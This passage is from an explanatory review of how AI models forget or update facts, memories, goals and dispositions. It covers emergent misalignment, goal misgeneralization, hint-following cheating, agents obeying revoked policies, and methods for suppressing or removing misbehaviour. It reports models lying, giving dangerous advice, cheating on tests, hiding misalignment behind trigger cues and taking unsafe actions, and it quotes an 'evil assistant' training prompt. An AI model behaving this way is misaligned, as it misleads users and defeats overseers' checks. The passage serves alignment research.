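Ni and colleagues tested reworded questions but did not test facts that depend on the updated one. For example, when the president changes, so do the vice-president and often the party in the White House. A model that names Biden as president but still names Mike Pence as vice-president has learned a new sentence without updating the related facts.

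In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether updates to a model's knowledge spread to related facts. They compared an editing method, an unlearning method and LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices, across 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts from broad concepts down to specific cases, changed some of them, and asked questions that took several steps of reasoning. For example, if Lyon became the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower would no longer be in the capital.

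Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited concept was broad. Unlearning usually failed to change some related facts that should have changed. In the presidential example, editing might change who was president in 2019, while unlearning might leave Pence as vice president. The unlearning method also taught the replacement fact, so it resembled forgetting before learning.

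Neither editing nor unlearning was clearly better. Editing needed fewer examples and taught the models the change more strongly than unlearning did, but it preserved less of their other knowledge and made them less reliable on questions outside the edited subject. LoRA was unstable, and Luo and colleagues considered it unreliable for repeated updates.

Another approach stores corrections outside the model's weights and looks them up when needed. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) found that existing methods of this kind protected other knowledge well but struggled with reworded questions.

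Learning the new answer also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the old one. Xu and colleagues count knowledge editing as removal only to the extent that researchers have tested whether the old fact still influences the model. Completely removing some facts would be a mistake anyway, because they can become true again. A developer who erased every trace of a Trump presidency from a model in 2021 would have had to teach it again in 2025.

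### Memories that fade

Many language-model agents keep written notes about their users and tasks, and look up relevant ones later. Notes are far easier to date or delete than facts in the weights, but old ones still cause errors. In one task in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors that the researchers examined. Agents often failed to apply changes such as one user's move from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

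Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, let each note lose strength over time:

strength after t days = starting strength × exp(−λ · tᵇ)

λ = 0.1 × exp(−μ × importance)

A note counts as more important if it is relevant to the current conversation, recent or often used. The parameter μ sets how strongly importance slows fading. The exponent b is 0.8 for long-term notes and 1.2 for short-term ones. At zero importance, a long-term note loses half its strength in about 11 days and a short-term one in about 5. Using a note strengthens it, and the system deletes notes that become too weak.

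In a simulated month of use, FadeMem kept 82.1% of critical facts, such as a user's preferences, using 55% of the storage. Mem0, a popular memory system, kept 78.4% using 100%. On questions that required combining several memories, FadeMem scored 29.4 and Mem0 scored 28.4. Removing the step that merges related notes lowered FadeMem's score to 13.6, and removing the step that resolves contradictions lowered it to 22.9. Neither test isolates the effect of fading.

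Fading also has trouble with outdated notes in particular. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory can remain highly relevant, so an agent will keep retrieving it, and in FadeMem each use makes the note stronger. FadeMem does have a separate rule for contradictions, which multiplies the older note's strength by

exp(−ρ × age gap)

where ρ sets the strength of the effect and the age gap runs from 0 to 1. If a user corrects a preference on the same day, the gap is close to zero and the rule barely weakens the old note.

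Discarding old material does the least harm when old situations never return. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes simulations by Yueyang Liu and colleagues in which a learner that could store 1,000 past examples did as well as one that could store a million on tasks where old situations never returned.

### Changes that nobody announces

People often do not say when an earlier statement no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work, then months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting cycling, at least for a while.

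Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. When the new information concerned the same thing as the old, such as the user's home city, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. But if the question assumed that the old fact was still true, it corrected the assumption only 30% of the time. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

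Memory systems often found the new information but failed to use it. One system, LightMem, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but answered 99% of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues then built a system that checks for affected notes whenever new information arrives and marks them as outdated. With the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at using the new facts in ordinary requests, where it got 32% right for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

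### Revoked instructions that still guide action

Marking a note as outdated helps only if the mark affects what the agent sees. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by giving them an old policy and its replacement. For example, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release, and the new one did not. An agent then received an ordinary request and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one.

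Two systems, one of them with a non-default setting, returned the revoked policy along with the current one and always ranked the revoked policy first. Across nine language models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% between models, with no clear link to their general ability. The models had little basis for choosing the current policy, because they received only the text of the two policies, without their dates or the label marking one as revoked.

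A filter that withheld revoked policies cut unsafe actions to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the model could not tell which facts were superseded. In one scenario, the stored item was a direct instruction to grant access instead of a general policy, and agents still followed it in 64% of trials after it was revoked.

The filter works only if someone or something marks the old policy as revoked. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, three of the five systems never recorded the revocation, and the other two recorded it in four and six of the nine scenarios. An early version of their safeguard guessed which policy was newer from the order of search results. With one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

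Deleting the old note would prevent this problem, but the agent may need the note to know what to avoid. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes an agent that had to avoid a preference its user had withdrawn. It recognised the preference in three different wordings because it had kept a record marked "retracted". But a user who asks an agent to forget a home address or a medical record needs the information deleted, and *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that developers have largely neglected this ability.

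### Outdated habits

A model can also keep a habit that an earlier round of training rewarded. Suppose developers once rewarded long answers, or taught a model to refuse every question about a certain drug, and later changed their minds. The model may have learned the new policy and still behave in the old way.

There is little evidence on replacing habits. The editing and forget-before-learning experiments changed facts, and the memory experiments changed written notes. None tested a habit stored in the weights, so their success rates may not apply to habits. Reversal learning experiments in animals do test habits, but in brains and on very simple tasks. The closest evidence from language models is the partial reset that helped a model recover from too much imitation.

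Habits are probably harder to replace than facts. An editing method needs a subject and a new answer, such as "president" and "Biden", and a tendency to write too much has neither. Fine-tuning can reward short answers, but only in the situations the developer thinks to include. Forgetting first could work in principle, because a developer can train a copy of the model on examples of the old habit and subtract the resulting change from the original. But Ni and colleagues found that subtracting the effect of full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed the model's basic abilities, even though they were only trying to remove facts.

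A habit may also be only partly outdated. A model that refuses every question about a drug should start explaining the normal dose but keep refusing to help someone poison a relative. To check this, developers would need to watch what the model does across many requests, including some where the old habit is still right. Asking the model about its policy would not be enough, since one model in Chao and colleagues' tests recognised direct changes 76% of the time but acted on them only 39% of the time.

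## Removing learned goals and dispositions

Developers may want to remove a habit because they have changed their minds about it. But a goal or a disposition (a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, such as being honest or careless) can be wrong from the start without anyone noticing, because it produces the right behaviour throughout training. Goals and dispositions are harder to remove than memorised examples, because it is often unclear what the model has learned or which training data taught it.

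### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

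The agent did collect some coins that happened to be in its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Changing the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

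### Which goal to forget

Suppose a developer wants the CoinRun agent to forget the goal of running right. The original training episodes can't serve as a forget set, because the agent runs right and reaches the coin in every successful one. Making those actions less likely would weaken both goals, along with the agent's ability to jump and dodge. The formal definition of unlearning doesn't help either, because a reference model retrained without examples of running right would have almost nothing to learn from.

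Bayes' rule shows why choosing a different subset of episodes would not help. For a set of training episodes D, the relative odds of the two goals are

Pr(coin | D) / Pr(right | D) = [Pr(D | coin) / Pr(D | right)] × [Pr(coin) / Pr(right)]

If both goals would lead to the same actions in every training level, the first ratio on the right is 1 whichever episodes D contains. That leaves the second ratio, which is the learner's initial preference between the goals. Suppose we now add a level with the coin in the middle, where the probability of stopping at the coin is 0.9 under the coin goal and 0.1 under the other. One such episode multiplies the odds in favour of the coin goal by 9, and three multiply them by 729. A neural network does not calculate these odds, but the example shows how a few episodes that separate the goals can matter more than thousands that do not.

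The training data also can't establish which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the developer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

A developer therefore needs episodes in which the two goals lead to different actions. Episodes in which the agent runs past a coin could make a good forget set. But a developer who can create levels for these episodes can also use ordinary training and reward the agent for reaching the coin. In CoinRun, that works well and forgetting seems to add nothing.

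### When forgetting could still help

CoinRun is an easy case because the game can reward the right behaviour automatically. Suppose instead that an AI research assistant sometimes invents data when it works on unsolved problems. A reviewer can recognise the invented data but cannot write the correct answer for the model to imitate. Unlearning needs only examples of the bad behaviour, which the reviewer can identify.

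Reinforcement learning can also work without correct answers, because developers can penalise the invented data. But it usually needs the model to make new attempts, which may be expensive or dangerous, while unlearning can use records of old ones. Neither method determines what the model will do instead. It might admit that it has no data or start exaggerating real results, so weakening a bad option is safest when the only alternative is good.

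Forgetting could also help if retraining leaves the old tendency in place for situations that the new examples do not cover. An agent might learn to fetch coins in the levels used for retraining and still run right elsewhere. Weakening the tendency itself could prevent the behaviour in situations that nobody thought to include, but only if researchers can find and target it. They have tested this mostly on emergent misalignment, where they know which training caused the bad behaviour.

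### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.

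*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original work, neither of which produced broad misalignment. In one, models were trained on secure code. In the other, they were trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that this request could explain the insecure code without the assistant being malicious. As in CoinRun, the original examples fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (act maliciously).

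*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping the training early therefore avoided the misalignment, with no need to remove it later, and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each, and another language model judges the answers. The rate of bad answers depends heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for what counts as bad, so rates are comparable only within one set of experiments.

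### Retraining on good examples

The obvious way to reverse emergent misalignment is to train the model on good answers, and this can seem to work quickly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the model then stayed aligned even when the researchers tried to misalign it again.

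But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the two sets, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. Some of the earlier success had evidently come from a superficial change in the answers.

Retraining can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests do not detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure training data, 0.41% were misaligned. That rate is still low, but it is about ten times the rate without that instruction.

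Mixing the good and bad examples worked much worse than training on the good ones afterwards. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But with the Python cue, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on good examples afterwards therefore seems to have overwritten much of the misaligned behaviour, while mixing taught the model when to show it. The experiments did not compare the two approaches under identical conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

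Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the behaviour seems expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prevented most misbehaviour when they later asked questions without an instruction. But innocent instructions, such as telling the model to be "maximally truth-seeking", could make it misbehave again. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model.

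Earlier work gives some reason to think that safety training can make a model forget unsafe examples more than other material. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained models on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, then on safe examples alone. A 7-billion-parameter model forgot the unsafe examples much more than the rest, while the smallest model, with about a third of a billion parameters, forgot all three kinds to a similar degree. But when the safe examples concerned a different type of harm from the unsafe ones, the larger model forgot the unsafe examples and the ordinary tasks at about the same rate.

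Zhao and colleagues used this difference to filter data before the real fine-tuning, removing the examples that a model forgot most after training on safe ones. This cut the toxicity of the fine-tuned model's output by 75% compared with no safety measures. They preferred filtering partly because models quickly recalled the unsafe material when trained on it again.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

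Some researchers restrict a model's internal representations during training so that it is less likely to learn something unwanted. An early example is concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025). In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied a related method to emergent misalignment. They searched for features that caused the bad behaviour instead of choosing the concepts to restrict in advance.

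They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity in one layer of a model into tens of thousands of features. The search had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it becomes misaligned, and find the features whose activity changed most.
2. Strengthen the change in each feature in the original model to see whether misalignment appears, and reverse it in the misaligned copy to see whether the misalignment decreases.
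3. Keep the features that have the strongest effect without making the answers incoherent.

This left 20 features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. If z is the activity of a feature and z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, the penalty for a feature that rises with misalignment is

max(0, z − z₀)²

For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. The method adds up these penalties, multiplies the total by a number λ and adds the result to the ordinary training loss. A feature that moves in the harmless direction adds no penalty. For example, if a feature that rises with misalignment goes from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, and if it goes from 2 to 1, the penalty is 0.

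In the test, the model had to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in general. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% and left the answers about as coherent as before.

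Penalising the same 20 features also worked for bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars, and for insecure code. One setting reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by 4%, averaged over several of these subjects. Penalising random features worked less well, so the reduction seems to depend on finding the right ones.

But misalignment gradually returned when the researchers trained for more passes through the data. They searched again and found new features in the same layer that could control it. Blocking both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower. The network had apparently learned another way to represent much the same tendency.

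Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method gave a better balance than four alternatives, including inoculation prompting and a penalty for changing the model's outputs. The four did not include the method that did best in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). That method mixes in ordinary examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. It would be a useful comparison because it needs no search for features.

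Blocking features prevents a disposition from forming, so it does not show that a developer can remove one that already exists. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closer. The researchers took a direction for honesty from the internal activity of an aligned model and used it to adjust the activity of a misaligned copy. This only partly reduced the copy's rate of misaligned answers, from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. But it fully restored honesty, raising the copy's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the aligned model's 56.3%. The adjustment happens while the model is answering and does not change the weights, so it suppresses the disposition without removing it.

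### Learning to recover from a bad start

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well developers can suppress bad behaviour a model has already learned, and whether it stays suppressed during further training. They created two kinds of misaligned model. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by including a professor's supposed opinion. The other was trained on insecure code and misbehaved broadly. For example, it might advise someone who said they were bored to take expired medicines.

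Their method, PEARL, builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. After a little of this training, nearly all the answers may be good from the first word, so the model gets hardly any practice at stopping once it has started to misbehave.

PEARL trains the model to recover from a bad start to an answer. The researchers first collect bad answers from the misaligned model. During training, they cut some of these off at a random point within the first 256 tokens, have the model continue from there, and score only the continuation. The model also answers the prompt normally, so it practises starting well too.

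Each answer's score r becomes an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of continuations from the same starting point, and PEARL limits A to between −2 and 2. Suppose four continuations of a bad beginning score 1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the continuation that recovers gets an advantage of about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. Comparing continuations only with others from the same starting point keeps the easy, normal starts from outweighing the rare recoveries.

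The cheating experiments used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL cut this rate from 70.3% to 2.0%. Training on correct answers cut it to 5.9%, GRPO to 6.6% and gradient ascent to 44.7%. The rate was 26.1% before the model was trained to cheat, so every method except gradient ascent did more than undo that training.

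Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6%, but only because the model could barely answer at all. It answered just 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. PEARL lowered the cheating rate to 1.6%, and the model answered 48.1% of those questions correctly.

To see whether cheating would return, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples of it. The cheating rate rose to 21.8% in the model previously treated with PEARL, compared with 35.5% in the one trained on correct answers and 36.3% in the one trained with GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, the effect of training on correct answers lasted better than that of PEARL. Training on correct answers may have an advantage when developers know exactly what triggers the behaviour and can write examples that show the right response.

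PEARL's advantage was clearer for broad misalignment, which had no single trigger to target. The researchers used 500 general safety questions and had another model score the answers. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on more insecure code. In the table, GRPO and PEARL were both applied after a short round of training on good answers.

| Misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
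|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never suppressed | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Training on good answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Training on scripted recoveries | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Gradient ascent on misaligned answers | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Each scripted recovery had the same kind of bad beginning that PEARL uses, then a fixed sentence that changed course, then a good answer. The benefit of training on these did not last nearly as well, so PEARL's benefit seems to come from practising recovery and not just from seeing bad beginnings. PEARL also samples up to three times as many answers as GRPO. When both methods sampled the same number, without the first round of training on good answers, 0.12% of answers were misaligned at the end of the test after PEARL, compared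 with 1.50% after GRPO.

The same language model scored the answers during training and in the main test, which could have rewarded PEARL for learning that model's preferences. When three other models judged the answers, PEARL still scored best at the end of the test. It also kept misalignment at 2.0% or less on 48 questions not used in training. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions without hints was 53.3%, close to the original model's 55.2%.

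Rao and colleagues found that long safe answers could make a model look resistant to misalignment. This is a reason for some caution about PEARL's results, because the safety answers in He and colleagues' experiments averaged about 300 words. But training directly on those answers gave much less protection than PEARL, so their length cannot explain all of PEARL's success.

Insecure code raised the original model's misalignment rate to 26.5% (first row of the table), even though that model had never been misaligned. If PEARL had only erased the earlier training, the treated model should have become misaligned about as easily. It was far more resistant, so PEARL must have taught it something new. That is good for safety, but it is different from forgetting, and the old tendency may still be in the weights.

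### Tracing bad answers to preference data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, tried to remove the cause of bad answers in language models trained on human preferences. In this training, people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Some choices may be mistaken, or may teach a lesson that is right for one prompt but wrong for another.

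The language model never trains on these comparisons directly, so developers cannot simply run its training on them backwards. Liu and colleagues instead changed the reward model:

1. Identify bad answers from the language model on a small set of prompts.
2. Find the comparisons that seem to have given each bad answer a high score.
3. Use gradient ascent to weaken the effect of those comparisons on the reward model.
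4. Fine-tune the language model with the new reward model on the prompts that had bad answers, while keeping its responses to the other prompts close to what they were.

In the second step, the method represents each comparison by the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. It then looks for a group of nearby comparisons whose weighted average is as close as possible to the features of the bad answer. For example, two comparisons might match those features exactly when given weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If their reward differences are 4 and 2, the bad answer's reward is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

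The researchers tested the method on models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, in conversations and summaries, using 500 prompts to look for bad answers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those from before preference training, and the win rate was the share it judged better. In conversations, the method raised the smallest model's win rate from 68.0% to 78.5%. On summaries, it raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 68.4% to 72.5% with one training algorithm and from 67.9% to 78.1% with another.

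The improvement carried over to new prompts, but this does not prove that the method found the cause of the bad answers. A comparison can resemble a bad answer without having produced it. The models also received extra training aimed at their weak points, which the models they were measured against in the main experiments did not. A better test would unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons and then fine-tune in the same way. There was also some sign of harm to other answers, because the gains were smaller across all 500 prompts than on those that had bad answers.

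Tracing is most promising when a limited group of misleading examples caused the problem. It would not help the CoinRun agent, because all its successful training episodes support the wrong goal and the right one equally.

### Removing abilities that a model does not need

If developers can't identify a wrong goal, they could remove the abilities that would make it dangerous. Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2023 that a model for high-stakes work should know and be able to do only what the work requires. A model that helps with tax returns does not need to know how to grow a virus. They argue that safety training often leaves dangerous abilities in place, and that clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring them back. Removing these abilities could also limit the harm from unforeseen failures.

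Developers could use deliberate forgetting to keep only what a task needs or to remove particular dangers. The first approach protects against more unforeseen dangers, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant, whose users may need almost anything. The second requires someone to list the dangers. Facts are the easiest target, because developers can leave them out of the training data and let authorised users look them up. Skills are harder, since growing a pathogen for a vaccine takes many of the same skills as growing one for a weapon.

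Deceit is an especially awkward case because removing all knowledge of it could make a model less safe. The model would be unable to recognise a fraudulent invoice and would be easy to manipulate. It might also fail to detect when another AI model was lying.

One reply is that deceiving people and recognising deceit are different skills. Engineers have long trained one network to forge images and a separate one to detect the forgeries. Within a single language model, the two skills probably overlap more. A model that can tell which lies people will notice can use that knowledge to choose lies that go unnoticed. Still, developers might be able to weaken a model's tendency to deceive without removing its knowledge of deception.

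The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some support for this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models could still give bad financial advice when their training called for it, but they became much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The honesty direction from an aligned model also worked in a misaligned one, which suggests that the misaligned model still represented honesty in much the same way. Neither experiment tested whether a model could lose the skill of deceiving people and remain good at detecting deceit.

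### Whether a value can be a target

To remove a value directly, developers would need something in the model that corresponds to it. There is some evidence of this for emergent misalignment. Researchers have found similar directions in the internal activity of models that became misaligned through different training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also examined attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of the text, and found three of the five highest-ranked heads in the same locations in every fine-tuned model. But heads in the same location may not have the same function. The features that returned after longer training in the BLOCK-EM experiments also suggest that a tendency can have more than one form.

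*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. An edit that lowers the overall rate might therefore remove one kind of bad behaviour and leave another.

Even in CoinRun, the agent had more than one wrong goal. One part of it chose its moves and another estimated how much reward to expect. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The part that estimated reward had learned to predict it at the wall, while the part that chose moves had learned to run right, so correcting one would not necessarily have corrected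 the other.

Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, without assuming that the network stores it anywhere. They compare how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, an agent that headed for the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, while one that had memorised a route and then got stuck had a probability of about 7%. Under this definition, "running right" is a useful summary that predicts what an agent will do in new levels, but it does not identify any weights to edit.

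The evidence about goals in language models is weaker. The emergent misalignment tests mostly examine answers to single questions, and a model that writes about wanting power may not try to gain any when it acts as an agent. To show that training had removed a goal, researchers would need to test the model in new situations where that goal and the intended one would lead to different actions, as they did by moving the coin.

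## Whether forgotten behaviour comes back

A model can behave well in every situation its developers test and still return to its old behaviour after training on something else. This is easiest to study with facts, because researchers can list what a model knew and check each item afterwards. In mice, reminders revived memories that had seemed lost. Many models trained to forget facts also retain knowledge that no longer appears in their answers.

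### A test with held-out facts

A relearning test that uses the forgotten facts themselves may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on the others:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
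2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The year of one event can't be worked out from the year of another, so if the held-out answers return, they must have been in the weights all along.

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second model that grew up in a world where the date was 1949. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

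I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger relied on a ratio of two accuracies on the held-out facts:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

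One study tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain loss, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads text it is meant to forget. The settings used lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% with every method. Making RMU much stronger ruined the model's other knowledge, yet retraining still brought back much of what it was meant to forget.

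The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing would give the right answer to about a quarter of four-option questions, so very little had come back. The invented authors in the TOFU benchmark are also added by fine-tuning, so good results on it may exaggerate how well a method would remove facts learned in pretraining.

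Deeb and Roger checked their test in two ways. A model that had never seen the birthdays got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right after retraining, so learning some birthdays did not reveal the others. They also built a model that was certain to retain birthdays after unlearning, by storing them in the first half of its layers and training only the second half to suppress them. Its accuracy on these birthdays was 35% after unlearning and quickly rose to 83% with retraining.

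A low recovery rate does not prove removal. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some of them would not uncover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it does not suit a skill such as programming, where practising one part improves the others. It does not suit goals and dispositions for the same reason.

### Identical answers from different weights

Some relearning tests need a reference model that never trained on the forgotten material, because even such a model can pick up some of it during later training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found this in a network that predicts links between items in a database, which recovered some of the forgotten facts even though it had been retrained without them. Relearning therefore shows that an unlearned model retained the material only if the model recovers more of it than the reference does, or recovers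 it faster.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used such a reference to show that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on text in both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the reference did.

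A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, also gave the same outputs, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Experiments with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, showed the same pattern. So even perfect agreement with a properly retrained model on the forget and retain sets does not show that the knowledge is gone.

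### Losing access and losing the facts

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, a study of accidental forgetting by Palit, Draye and colleagues (October 2026), helps to explain how knowledge can disappear from a model's answers but remain in its weights. The researchers trained a network on invented biographies of two groups of people, then on biographies of new people. Each fact followed a template, such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]". The first group's hometowns all came from one half of a list of cities, while those of the second group and the new people came from the other half.

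When training on the new people began, the network's recall of the first group collapsed. It then partly recovered, although none of the old facts appeared in the training data, before slowly declining. When the new hometowns came from both halves of the list, recall declined slowly throughout.

The collapse happened because the network represents all questions about hometowns in a similar way, so learning one answer shifts its responses to all of them. Suppose the right answer for someone in the first group is Boston, which scores 5. Chicago, from the same half of the list, scores 2, and Denver, from the other half, scores 3. If training on the new people adds 4 to every city in Denver's half, Denver rises to 7 and the network gives the wrong answer. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the network has kept what it learned about this person.

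Palit and colleagues separated the change in the scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = c + v

c is the average change across all the first group's facts of the same type, and v is the rest of the change for a particular fact. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse was a loss of access shared by the old facts, while the slow decline came from each fact eroding separately.

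The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that keeps the overall size of a network's internal signals fixed. As the shared shift grows, the part of the signal that identifies each person therefore shrinks. This does no harm until the network starts to learn the new people individually. The shift then interferes with learning, so training reverses it, and the old facts become readable again.

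Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Its recall of facts it had known fell and then recovered as it trained on invented people with random employers and hometowns. When it trained on real products and their manufacturers, recall fell and did not recover. The researchers' explanation is that a type of product hints at its manufacturer (a car probably comes from a carmaker), so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Most of the forgotten facts were still in the model, though, since subtracting the largest component of the change in each weight matrix restored recall in both cases. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

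The study tested only one pretrained model, and its two kinds of new facts differed in other ways. Applying the results to deliberate forgetting also requires a further inference. But if an unlearning method mostly produces a shared shift, its effects will look thorough and be easy to reverse. Measuring accuracy at a single point in time cannot distinguish such a shift from erosion.

### The squeezing effect

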